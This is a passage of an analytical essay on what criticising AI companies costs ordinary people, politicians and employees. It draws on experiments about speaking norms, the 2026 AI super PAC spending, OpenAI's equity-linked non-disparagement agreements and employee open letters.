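The best experimental evidence on how fast such a norm can change concerns immigration. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) tested whether Donald Trump's success in the 2016 election made Americans more willing to express anti-immigrant views in public.

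The researchers first ran the experiment online in the two weeks before the election, in eight states that Trump was certain to win. They offered each participant an extra dollar for authorising a donation to an organisation that wants much less immigration, and quoted its founder's wish for a European-American majority. They promised half of the participants complete anonymity and told the other half that a researcher might contact them about their answers. Some participants in each half had also just read that Trump had a 100% chance of winning their state. In the week after the election, the researchers repeated the experiment with some of those who had not read this.

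The main experiment, in 2018, involved 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. Hillary Clinton had won the county and Trump had won the wider metropolitan area, and the researchers told each participant one of these facts. Half of the participants read that the website would show only percentages, and the other half read that it would show individual decisions to other local participants.

| Experiment | What participants knew | Donated in private | Donated in public |
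|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, before the election | No forecast from the researchers | 54% | 34% |
| 2016, before the election | Trump was certain to win their state | 47% | 46% |
| 2016, after the election | Trump had won | 49% | 48% |
| 2018, Pittsburgh | Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
| 2018, Pittsburgh | Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

In Pittsburgh, the news about Trump hardly affected private donations but raised public ones by 13 points. The news apparently made people who were already hostile to immigrants less afraid to show it, rather than making people more hostile. The 2016 figures, in the online appendix to *From Extreme to Mainstream*, follow the same pattern but are less certain, because each group had only about 80 to 110 people and the change in the gap was borderline statistically significant.

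The news also changed people's beliefs about their neighbours. Participants who read that Clinton had won guessed that 43% of Pittsburgh voters would agree with the founder's statement, compared with 50% among those who read that Trump had won. Both groups guessed after the donation, so some people may have adjusted their answers to justify what they had just done.

A further experiment tested how other people treated donors. In November 2018, 1,830 Democrats each received $2 to divide between themselves and someone who had made the donation. On average, they gave about 80 cents if the person had donated privately, or publicly in an area that Clinton won. They gave 88 cents if the person had donated publicly in an area that Trump won, and the share who gave nothing fell from about 20% to 8%. Bursztyn and colleagues explain that a public donation in a Trump area might reflect pressure to fit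 in, so it is weaker evidence of what the donor thinks.

In the speaking rule, an opinion that seems more popular has a higher p and may also have a lower c, because listeners who still disagree judge the speaker less harshly. The second effect was modest. The difference in average gifts between the two public conditions was borderline significant, and the Democrats were judging strangers they would never meet.

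### From immigration to companies

The finding from these experiments most likely to apply to companies is that public criticism can change without a change in private opinion. News about what other people think can lead people to voice criticism they already held, and can do so within days. If open criticism of OpenAI doubled in a month, that would not necessarily mean twice as many people disliked it.

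The size of the effect is harder to apply to criticism of AI companies. News of Trump's victory could increase public donations because a third or more of the people willing to donate in private were unwilling to do so in public. If people already criticise AI companies as freely in public as in private, there is no such gap to close. Many listeners doubt the character of someone who expresses hostility to immigrants. Complaining about a rich company carries less of that risk with most audiences, so the gap is probably smaller for AI companies.

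The speaking rule treats every listener as equally important, but an employee may have one manager who matters more than all her colleagues. Suppose that b is 2, as before, and that there is a 20% chance that her manager will punish her by taking away something worth 15. That adds 3 to the expected penalty, which is more than b, so she stays quiet even if every colleague agrees with her. A law against retaliation could help her much more than a poll showing that most Americans dislike her employer.

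The participants also had little at stake, since they could gain a dollar and might be embarrassed in front of strangers. An experiment with such small stakes can show that beliefs about others matter, but not that those beliefs would outweigh a salary or a research grant.

### Events that change beliefs about others

An election result is unusually convincing evidence of what people privately think because they vote in secret, large numbers take part and everyone learns the result at the same time. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that a referendum in the late Soviet Union would have quickly shown people how many others opposed communist rule. But people rarely get to vote specifically on a company. A candidate who campaigns against AI firms may win because of petrol prices, and people will disagree about what the victory meant.

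Published polls measure opinion directly. In a separate experiment, the same researchers told people how popular anti-Muslim opinions were locally, without mentioning an election, and the effect on public donations was similar. But many people never see polls, and those who do may not believe them. A person who reads a poll alone also can't be sure that her colleagues have read it.

Protest shows people who disapprove that others do too. The students who booed Eric Schmidt all heard one another, so each knew that the others also knew the disapproval was shared. As in Granovetter's threshold model, protest also encourages people who will speak up only after some others have, because they can see that others have gone first. However, protesters are seldom typical of the wider public, and a small turnout can persuade sympathisers that they are alone.

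Some speakers have more influence than others. Kuran gives each person a weight in public sentiment, so an army lieutenant stationed in the capital matters more than a peasant in a remote village. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* likewise concludes that a group's most visible members have a disproportionate influence on how the group sees itself.

Criticism is especially informative when it comes from someone unexpected. Suppose an observer thinks discontent inside an AI company is equally likely to be widespread or rare. A senior engineer there has a 10% chance of criticising the company publicly if discontent is widespread, and a 1% chance if it is rare. If she does, the probability that discontent is widespread rises from 50% to 91%. A professional campaigner would probably attack the company either way, with a 95% chance if discontent is widespread and a 90% chance if it is rare,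 so the campaigner's criticism raises the probability only to 51%. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning explains why one resignation letter can change more minds than many press releases from campaigners. The engineer's criticism has this effect only if listeners think she is in a position to know and has nothing to gain.

### Does correcting the belief change behaviour?

The largest tests of this idea outside the laboratory have been about climate change, because people in many countries underestimate how many others share their concern about it. The results are mostly disappointing.

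*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* tested 3,653 adults in 11 countries. In every country, people underestimated how common pro-climate views were, by 7.5% in Indonesia and up to 20.8% in Brazil. Telling them the true figures was largely ineffective. The one possible exception was willingness to express a pro-climate opinion, the outcome most relevant here, but the effect was tiny (0.05 on the study's scale, with a plausible range from −0.02 to 0.11, which includes zero).

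In an experiment before Germany's 2021 federal election, Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues surveyed 2,801 people and showed half of them a page of real poll results about climate policy (*Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, 2026). Two weeks later, 2,019 of the participants answered again. Those who had seen the page estimated public support for climate action and specific policies to be two to three points higher than the others did. Among people whose initial estimates were lowest, the effect on perceived support for a carbon tax was about eight points.

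The page had no measurable effect on people's own support for climate policies or on their intention to fly less, take public transport or switch energy supplier. It made them think parliament was more likely to act, but that effect was gone two weeks later.

The average misperception was also smaller than the researchers had expected. Germans slightly overestimated support for most of the policies on average. For example, they guessed that 47% of people supported a carbon tax, when 41% did. Individual guesses were often wrong by 14 to 20 points, but overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. A campaign based on the assumption that everyone underestimates support would have told many Germans something they already believed.

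Barnfield and colleagues did not measure whether people would speak up, so we can conclude little about open criticism from their null results. They describe a more relevant study from 2016, in which Geiger and Swim found that American psychology students were more willing to discuss climate change when led to believe that their peers agreed with them. But Geiger and Swim gave some students false information about their peers, which an honest campaign couldn't do. It may also be easier to discourage people than to encourage them. In another American study, people became less willing to change their habits when falsely told that few others would change theirs, but there was often no effect when they were told that most others would.

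The speaking rule helps explain why corrections do so little. If sympathisers' cut-offs were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a three-point rise in the share of people they expect to agree would raise the share of sympathisers who speak by only about three points, which most surveys could barely detect. In Pittsburgh, guesses about local opinion rose by about five and a half points among people who donated or refused publicly, yet public donations rose by 13 points, though the estimate is imprecise. Many cut-offs there may have been close to one half, where the news about Trump moved people's guesses. Corrections in the climate studies may also have had little effect because few people face real consequences for saying they worry about the climate.

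This evidence suggests that publishing another poll would get critics of AI companies to speak openly only if they fear a penalty, underestimate how many others agree, and would speak if they knew the real number. Nobody has measured how many such people there are. Gavrilets and colleagues conclude from their model that where the penalty itself keeps people quiet, lowering it through anonymity or legal protection works better than information. They compared strict and permissive national cultures, but the same reasoning may apply to a strict workplace.

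### Signs that a norm has changed

An opinion poll alone can't show whether criticism has become more acceptable. In Pittsburgh, an anonymous survey would have found almost no difference between the two groups, but their public behaviour differed by more than half. The table sets out what researchers should expect if people dislike AI companies more than before but feel no freer to say so, and if they feel freer to say so but their private opinions haven't changed.

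| What researchers could measure | Only private opinion has worsened | Only the norm has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval in anonymous answers | Rises | Stays the same |
| Disapproval under people's own names | Rises little | Rises toward the anonymous figure |
| Guesses about how many others disapprove | Change little | Usually rise |
| Penalties for people who criticise | Stay the same | Fall |
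| Who criticises openly | Mostly people with little to lose | Also people with a good deal to lose |

The last row is the easiest to observe without a survey. Some people will criticise a company in any climate, so many angry posts from familiar opponents are weak evidence of a new norm. Open complaints from junior employees, suppliers or researchers who depend on the company's money would be much stronger evidence, especially if those people kept their positions afterwards. A new norm should also outlast the event that started it. If people stop criticising a company a month after a scandal, they may have felt safe only while many others were criticising it too.

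Noelle-Neumann's train question would be easy to adapt. A pollster could ask the same people each year whether they would criticise OpenAI to strangers on a train, to their friends and to their manager, and compare the answers with what they say about the company anonymously. Admirers should be asked whether they would defend OpenAI in the same settings. If they become reluctant to do so while critics talk freely, the social penalty for speaking has moved from critics to admirers. Open criticism could then exceed private disapproval, because some people would criticise OpenAI only to please their listeners.

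## What criticism costs ordinary people and politicians

People who think attacking AI companies carries little risk usually have politicians or intellectuals in mind. In October, Dayen wrote in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (2026) that even the industry's richest figures were holding back on campaign spending because their money might hurt the candidates it supported. In August, *Hated big tech* (2026), an article in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, had described the American midterm campaign as a contest to shout loudest against AI. In *Why smart people make weak arguments*, the blogger joshdmay argues that intellectuals even benefit from criticizing AI companies, because they gain "attention and clout" by telling anxious readers what they want to hear.

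The forum post *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) argued that people were singling out OpenAI because its products and public statements made criticism "easy to formulate".

These writers based their judgment on critics who had already spoken, and people who kept quiet are much harder to observe. Not everyone agrees that criticism carries little risk. Another forum post, *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working*, treats denouncing the staff of AI companies as an act of courage, because they may be the reader's friends, housemates or relatives. The same remark may carry no risk for someone without such ties.

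### Misjudging the audience

People who overestimate how many listeners share their hostility will underestimate how much expressing it will hurt them. The best evidence that people make this kind of mistake about AI comes from *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI*, which found that people underestimate how much others like AI. The error appeared in the survey and in all three experiments, each with about 250 participants, and had a medium-sized effect on people's own willingness to adopt AI.

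Under the speaking rule, such an error could make hostility seem less risky than it is. Suppose again that the benefit of speaking is 2 and the largest possible penalty is 5. An office worker who thinks 70% of her colleagues dislike AI expects a penalty of 1.5 for saying that she dislikes it too. That is less than the benefit, so she speaks. If only 40% of them dislike it, the penalty is 3, and she would have been better off keeping quiet. She may never find this out, because her colleagues may stop asking her to lunch without telling her why.

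It is unclear whether many people are wrong by that much. Someone who underestimates how much her colleagues like AI may think they are indifferent, not hostile. The study also measured whether people would use AI, not whether they would criticise it. Part of the effect on use came through how effective and risky people thought AI would be. They may have reasoned that a tool others disliked probably didn't work well, which has little to do with fear of disapproval.

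It is even harder to infer the penalty for criticising AI companies from people's attitudes toward AI. A colleague who loves ChatGPT may be happy to hear someone attack Sam Altman. An employee who sees everyone around her using ChatGPT might conclude that they approve of OpenAI, when most of them distrust it. She would then overestimate the penalty for criticising the company while underestimating the penalty for criticising the technology.

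Research on other political subjects suggests that people often overestimate the penalty for an opinion. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently overestimate the social backlash of changing their political beliefs*, describes a study which found that people expected their political allies to judge them more harshly for changing their minds than those allies actually would, and hid their new views as a result. A Republican who has turned against the AI industry might keep quiet for this reason even if her friends would hardly mind. But most people who dislike AI companies haven't had to break with their party, since distrust of the companies is common in both parties.

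### Does praise cost more than criticism?

If the social penalty has moved from critics of AI to its admirers, some admirers should be facing it. The closest evidence concerns people who use AI at work. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants in total, which found that people who use AI at work expect others to think them less competent and less motivated, and that others do.

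*Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, a poster by Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), describes the individual experiments. In the first, employees expected to seem lazier and less competent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source. In the second, people rated employees who had used AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than those who had other help or none. In the third, a hiring task with a real incentive to choose well, participants who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

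According to the Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, people who used AI fared worse than people who used other software, so at least part of the penalty is specific to AI. The penalty can also lead employees to hide their use of AI.

*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate experiment in which reviewers assessed identical computer code and only the account of how an engineer had produced it varied. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and for older workers.

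These experiments concern the use of AI and include nobody who criticises it, so they don't show whether praising AI now brings a greater social penalty than criticising it. The penalty for using AI seems to come from a suspicion that users are avoiding effort. A colleague who says she admires Anthropic but writes every report herself gives nobody a reason to think her lazy. In a firm whose managers are pushing everyone to use Copilot, a critic of AI might seem more diligent than her colleagues, or just difficult.

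The penalty for using AI also depends on the audience. In the hiring task, it came from people who didn't use AI. That group has shrunk since the researchers presented those results in 2024, which should have reduced the penalty, though growing hostility to AI could have increased it again among the remaining non-users. But hardly any non-users in Pew's survey gave fear of others' judgement as a major reason for not using AI, so any remaining penalty isn't what deters most of them.

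A fairly simple experiment could compare the effects of praise and criticism, but nobody appears to have published one. Participants would read about a job candidate who had praised OpenAI in a work chat, criticised it there, or talked about football, and would then decide whether to hire the candidate. The difference between the first two groups would show which opinion hurts the candidate's chances more. Running the experiment separately with software engineers, teachers and nurses would show how much the result depends on the participants' profession.

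### Graduates who booed

The most vivid examples of people being jeered for praising AI came from the commencement season of May 2026. The best-known speaker was Gloria Caulfield, a Florida real-estate executive. According to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, she was booed after telling graduates that "artificial intelligence is the next Industrial Revolution", and the video spread widely online. Axios suggested that she could have avoided the jeers by looking at the polls, since only 18% of people aged 14 to 29 had told Gallup they felt hopeful about AI.

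The episode shows that someone can now lose a young audience's goodwill by praising AI, even with a remark about the future that would once have seemed harmless. Caulfield didn't work for an AI company, so the graduates had no reason to dislike her before she mentioned AI. The episode also shows that at least some of them expected the people around them to agree, or felt safe enough not to care.

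The booing is much weaker evidence about attitudes toward AI companies. Caulfield praised a technology, and the crowd may have been booing the thought of competing with it for a first job. Graduates also booed Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, which is a closer case, but he too was talking about AI's arrival.

Booing in a crowd also involves about as little effort and risk as any form of criticism. A tenth of a large audience can drown out a speaker while everyone else sits in embarrassed silence, so the noise doesn't show how many people took part. Speeches about AI that get polite applause don't go viral, so the famous videos don't show how often speakers talked about AI without being booed.

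People may be more polite face to face. Axios reports that executives at several leading AI companies were surprised to learn how negative public opinion was. Rahul Vohra, who runs an email company that sells an AI assistant, said of the backlash, "We don't really see that." Executives may mostly meet people who like AI, but some of those they meet probably dislike it and don't say so to someone who could hire them or invest in their business.

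### Cancelled subscriptions and local protests

Customers can criticise a company by leaving it, and they usually lose very little by doing so. The clearest case arose from Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration, which designated the company a threat to the national security supply chain on 27 February 2026 and banned it from government contracts. OpenAI quickly stepped in, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. A forum post written soon afterwards, *OpenAI employees, now is the time to stop doing good work*, mentions that many people were announcing on social media that they were cancelling their OpenAI subscriptions and moving to Anthropic.

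There seems to be no verified count of how many people quit ChatGPT. Social media posts are a poor substitute, because some people announce a cancellation but don't go through with it, and others leave without telling anyone. Nearly 120 million American adults used ChatGPT that February, so a million departures would have been an impressive protest but less than 1% of those users. Pew could find out whether users moved in large numbers by repeating its February question about which chatbots people use.

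The cancellations were evidence of criticism that required little sacrifice. A customer who switches from ChatGPT to Claude loses some saved conversations but gets a similar product, and her friends may admire her for it. She is still paying an AI company, so her protest against OpenAI's conduct shouldn't be counted as hostility to the whole industry.

Residents who oppose a data centre have more at stake, because they may come into conflict with public officials as well as with neighbours who want the construction work or the tax revenue. *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026), an article in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, says some governments have used AI's promised benefits to justify silencing dissent against data centres. Jacobin is on the protesters' side, and its general claim doesn't show how common this is. Most of these residents probably have a majority of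 their neighbours behind them, but that is not much help against a hostile council or police force.

### What a candidate risks

A politician who attacks AI companies may gain votes, but she may also lose donors and face heavy advertising against her. In American elections, those ads would come mostly from super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate.

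The AI industry copied its political spending plan from cryptocurrency companies. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that the crypto super PAC Fairshake built up a very large fund, then used it to punish candidates who opposed the rules it wanted and reward friendly ones in both parties. Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024.

Leading the Future, the fund that Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife supported, is the largest AI super PAC network. It launched in August 2025 and advocates light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reports that it raised $125 million to use against candidates in both parties. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and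 Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each.

The threat had some effect. In September 2026, Democratic consultants were privately advising candidates in battleground districts to avoid talking about AI regulation because they feared technology groups would spend heavily against those candidates. *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's report that the advice came from strategists in three of the most important House races. One critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'F*ck the Consultants'* (2026) called it "wild" that candidates were avoiding an issue where most voters agreed with them.

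The advice may have been sensible all the same. Suppose that attacking AI companies would improve a candidate's margin by 1.5 points, and that there is a 30% chance of provoking an advertising campaign that reduces it by 3 points. On average she gains 0.6 points. But her choice depends on where she stands:

| | Stays quiet | Attacks, no advertising (70%) | Attacks, heavy advertising (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
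| Candidate leading by 1 point | Wins by 1 | Wins by 2.5 | Loses by 0.5 |
| Candidate trailing by 1 point | Loses by 1 | Wins by 0.5 | Loses by 2.5 |

By taking the popular position, the leader goes from a certain win to a 70% chance of winning, while the trailing candidate goes from certain defeat to the same 70% chance. The numbers are invented, and real candidates never know their exact margin. But the example shows why a front-runner in a close race can be afraid to take a popular position, and why the loudest critics may be people in safe seats and people who expect to lose.

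Caution went beyond those three districts. In September, Winsor (2026) reported in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* that Democratic strategists thought the backlash against large technology companies was ideal for their party, but that party leaders seemed reluctant to take it up except on data centres.

Republicans who attack the AI industry also risk annoying some of Donald Trump's most generous supporters. When AI executives had lunch with him at the White House that month, the campaign group Public Citizen added up what they, their families and their companies had given to his campaigns and other causes. Dayen gives the total as $227 million, including $105 million from Elon Musk and $23 million from Mark Zuckerberg. That includes money for the inauguration, the White House ballroom and legal settlements, so only part of it could help anyone else win an election.

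### What the money did in 2026

Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Some of the money came from people who wanted more regulation, mainly through Public First, a group with substantial support from Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and his company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of that money went to elections.

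Smaller groups joined in as the vote approached. The table combines figures from Stan and from Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

| Group | Position on AI | Reported spending |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation | $28.4 million by mid-October |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | About $15 million on one primary, and more elsewhere |
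| Tomorrow Together | Stronger safeguards | $4 million announced |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger safeguards | $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported |

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, and its mid-October total already includes some of that. Its share of the $79 million was therefore probably less than half. A politician who criticised AI companies could expect more financial support than the industry's reputation suggests, and some of it came from people at other AI companies.

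The biggest fight was the June primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, slightly less than Stan's figures imply but still over 40% of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries.

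Bores's loss is weak evidence that criticizing AI companies hurts politicians, because he had almost twice as much super PAC money behind him as against him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so Leading the Future had spent $8 million against Bores only for another supporter of regulation to win. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The race could still have served as a warning, since candidates elsewhere saw how much opposition spending a critic might attract, and the consultants were advising silence three months later.

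The wave of advertising they feared never arrived. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him the groups had realised how unpopular the industry was. That is plausible, but a group also has less need to attack candidates who have already gone quiet about the industry. The public record may also be incomplete, because Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

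In the only competitive general election race where Leading the Future spent heavily, two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." By then, Leading the Future had received no new donations between July and September, and Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million after OpenAI's staff objected.

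Campaign groups can make such results look better by supporting candidates who are already expected to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this worked for Fairshake, which claimed success in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to supporting candidates who lost. Sherrod Brown also won his Senate race, even though the crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep him out.

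*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side supported by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Crypto accounted for about two-thirds of the money, so the result mostly reflects crypto spending. It is relevant to AI because both industries used the same threat, and candidates have now seen it fail at a much larger scale than the AI groups could afford.

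### Did attacking the companies win votes?

The 2026 results can't show how much the industry's opposition hurts a candidate, because the Democrats won almost everywhere. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, where most Republicans supported by either side of the AI fight lost. Party seems to have mattered far more than AI money, since Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's if the money had decided those races.

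Commentators disagree about whether AI itself won votes. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says anger over data centres helped Democrats win, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes their victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI decided few people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). A later article, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), adds that AI was probably connected to issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and the feeling that government serves the wealthy.

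Hashim's view is more convincing, partly because Hashim favours strict AI regulation and had every reason to claim the election as a win for that cause. A party doesn't need a special issue to win when voters are unhappy with the president. It is therefore unclear whether politicians gained votes by attacking AI companies, but there is little sign that any lost votes by doing so.

Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Because the votes were secret, the results gave politicians across the country good evidence of private opinion. However, they exaggerate national opposition, because opponents are most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where a project is already unpopular. Voters can also reject a data centre because of its noise or water use without having any view of the company that wants to build it.

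Days before the vote, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) described Democrats turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry for the next presidential election. Association with AI leaders has also become embarrassing for politicians. *AI Leaders Become a Political Liability* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes an Axios report that even lawmakers who favour AI wished its founders would "shut up and just build their products".

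### Critics in both parties

Criticism of the AI industry from both parties would be a sign that politicians risk little by speaking out, because a Republican critic has to worry about the president as well as the industry. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

Several Republicans have nevertheless supported strict rules. Brett Guthrie, chair of the House committee responsible for technology, said in October that he favoured a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Representative Nathaniel Moran co-sponsored a bill to create one. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting his campaign, so he had evidently not made an enemy of the industry. Congress had also almost unanimously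 defeated an earlier attempt to stop states regulating AI (Schneier on Security, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*).

Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate nominee in Michigan, went further than most Democrats. In October he called for a ban on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and described the subject as "the existential crisis of our time".

Politicians can support regulation without being hostile to the companies. By September, the leaders of all the major AI companies were asking for federal legislation and a slower pace of development, so a Republican who backs a kill switch at least partly agrees with Amodei and Altman. Attacks on the companies' motives, wealth or closeness to Trump are a better test of the political risk of hostility. In 2026, those attacks came mainly from Democrats, who have less to lose by making them.

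There seems to be no reliable count of candidates who have pledged to refuse the AI industry's money, though such a pledge might look like a firmer sign of hostility. It would also be less of a sacrifice than it sounds. Super PACs aren't allowed to give candidates money anyway, and a candidate who returns an AI executive's cheque still can't stop a super PAC from buying advertisements that praise her or attack her opponent.

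Hashim expects members of Congress to fear Leading the Future less after its failures in November. That seems right for the next few months, while the results are fresh and the next election is far away. But the group finished the campaign with just over $20 million left, enough for two more fights as expensive as the one against Bores.

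## What criticism costs employees, researchers and campaigners

An AI company can do little to a politician except pay for hostile advertising. It has more power over its employees, whose salaries and shares it controls, and over outside researchers who need its models or funding. Campaigners usually need nothing from AI companies, but several of OpenAI's critics have had to respond to its lawyers.

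### Shares in exchange for silence

Employees of AI companies receive much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes theirs, as they work. In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that people leaving OpenAI were asked to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars (Piper, quoted in Willison 2024).

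Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He also said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it (Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). But leaked documents suggested that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms (Gizmodo, *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*). If he did sign them, his account is harder to accept, though he may not have read the clause.

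A threat like this can deter employees even if the company never carries it out. An employee with $2 million in shares who sees a 5% chance of losing them by speaking out faces an expected loss of $100,000, and few people would accept that to publish a complaint.

Press coverage forced OpenAI to change its policy six days after Vox's report. The company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, and Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised. The ban remained where OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee, so a few people may still have had to keep quiet. Sayidali and colleagues note that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

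Former staff have since been much blunter. Fortune (2025) reports that in April 2025 twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a declaration filed with it, the former researcher Todor Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" and alleged that he had lied to employees. Under the old terms, a former employee who wrote that could have lost all the shares they had earned. Markov also had a new job at Anthropic, so he didn't depend on Altman for his salary, though Anthropic competes with OpenAI.

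### Who signs their name

Twelve days after OpenAI's reversal, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know far more than governments about the dangers of their systems, and that confidentiality agreements stop employees from telling anyone else.

They asked the companies to drop any agreement that bans criticism over risks, and to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked the companies to let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets, and not to punish people who disclose confidential information after other routes have failed.

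Six of the eight former employees gave their names, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only one of the five current employees who did. The four still at OpenAI signed anonymously. OpenAI had just given up its threat to cancel shares, so these employees were presumably worried about their jobs.

The accusations were also rather vague. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying news coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. It suggests that the signatories' agreements kept them from saying more. Permission to criticise a company is less useful when critics can't describe their evidence, because listeners have to take their word for it.

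Many more employees spoke under their own names in 2026, at least on some subjects. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to keep the same limits as Anthropic on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Engadget counted more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. These employees were asking their companies to turn down government demands, and possibly government money.

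In July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development. Dario Amodei signed it, according to Fortune (2026). By Andrew Trask's count, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

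Signing the statement probably took little courage at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed too. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and it contained no demands on the companies themselves. The number of signatures is therefore much better evidence of how many employees worry about the pace of AI than of how many would defy their employer.

Sharper criticism came that September, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees backed parts of his account under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment means getting AI to do what people intend),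 put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

By November, the most alarming claims were coming from anonymous sources. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for Axios, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Axios they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

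These sources all spoke anonymously. The named remarks in the article, from Altman and Anthropic's alignment lead, came from earlier public posts. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

| Date | What current employees criticised | Did they give their names? |
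|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Their companies' secrecy agreements | One of five |
| July 2026 | The lack of tools for slowing AI down | Many, including senior executives |
| September 2026 | The race between companies and the lack of a plan | Two team leaders at Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Unreleased models and executives' priorities | None |

Employees seem willing to sign a warning about AI when their employer says something similar, but more reluctant to put their names to accusations against their own executives. The sources in November were also discussing confidential models, though, and even an engineer who agreed with everything Anthropic was doing might want anonymity before describing those models to a reporter.

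Hubinger's case is the best evidence that a current employee can say something awkward for their company and keep their job. In November, Mills still described him as Anthropic's alignment lead. But he is a senior researcher at a company that advertises its concern about safety, so his case is weak evidence that a junior engineer at xAI could do the same.

### What whistleblower law covers

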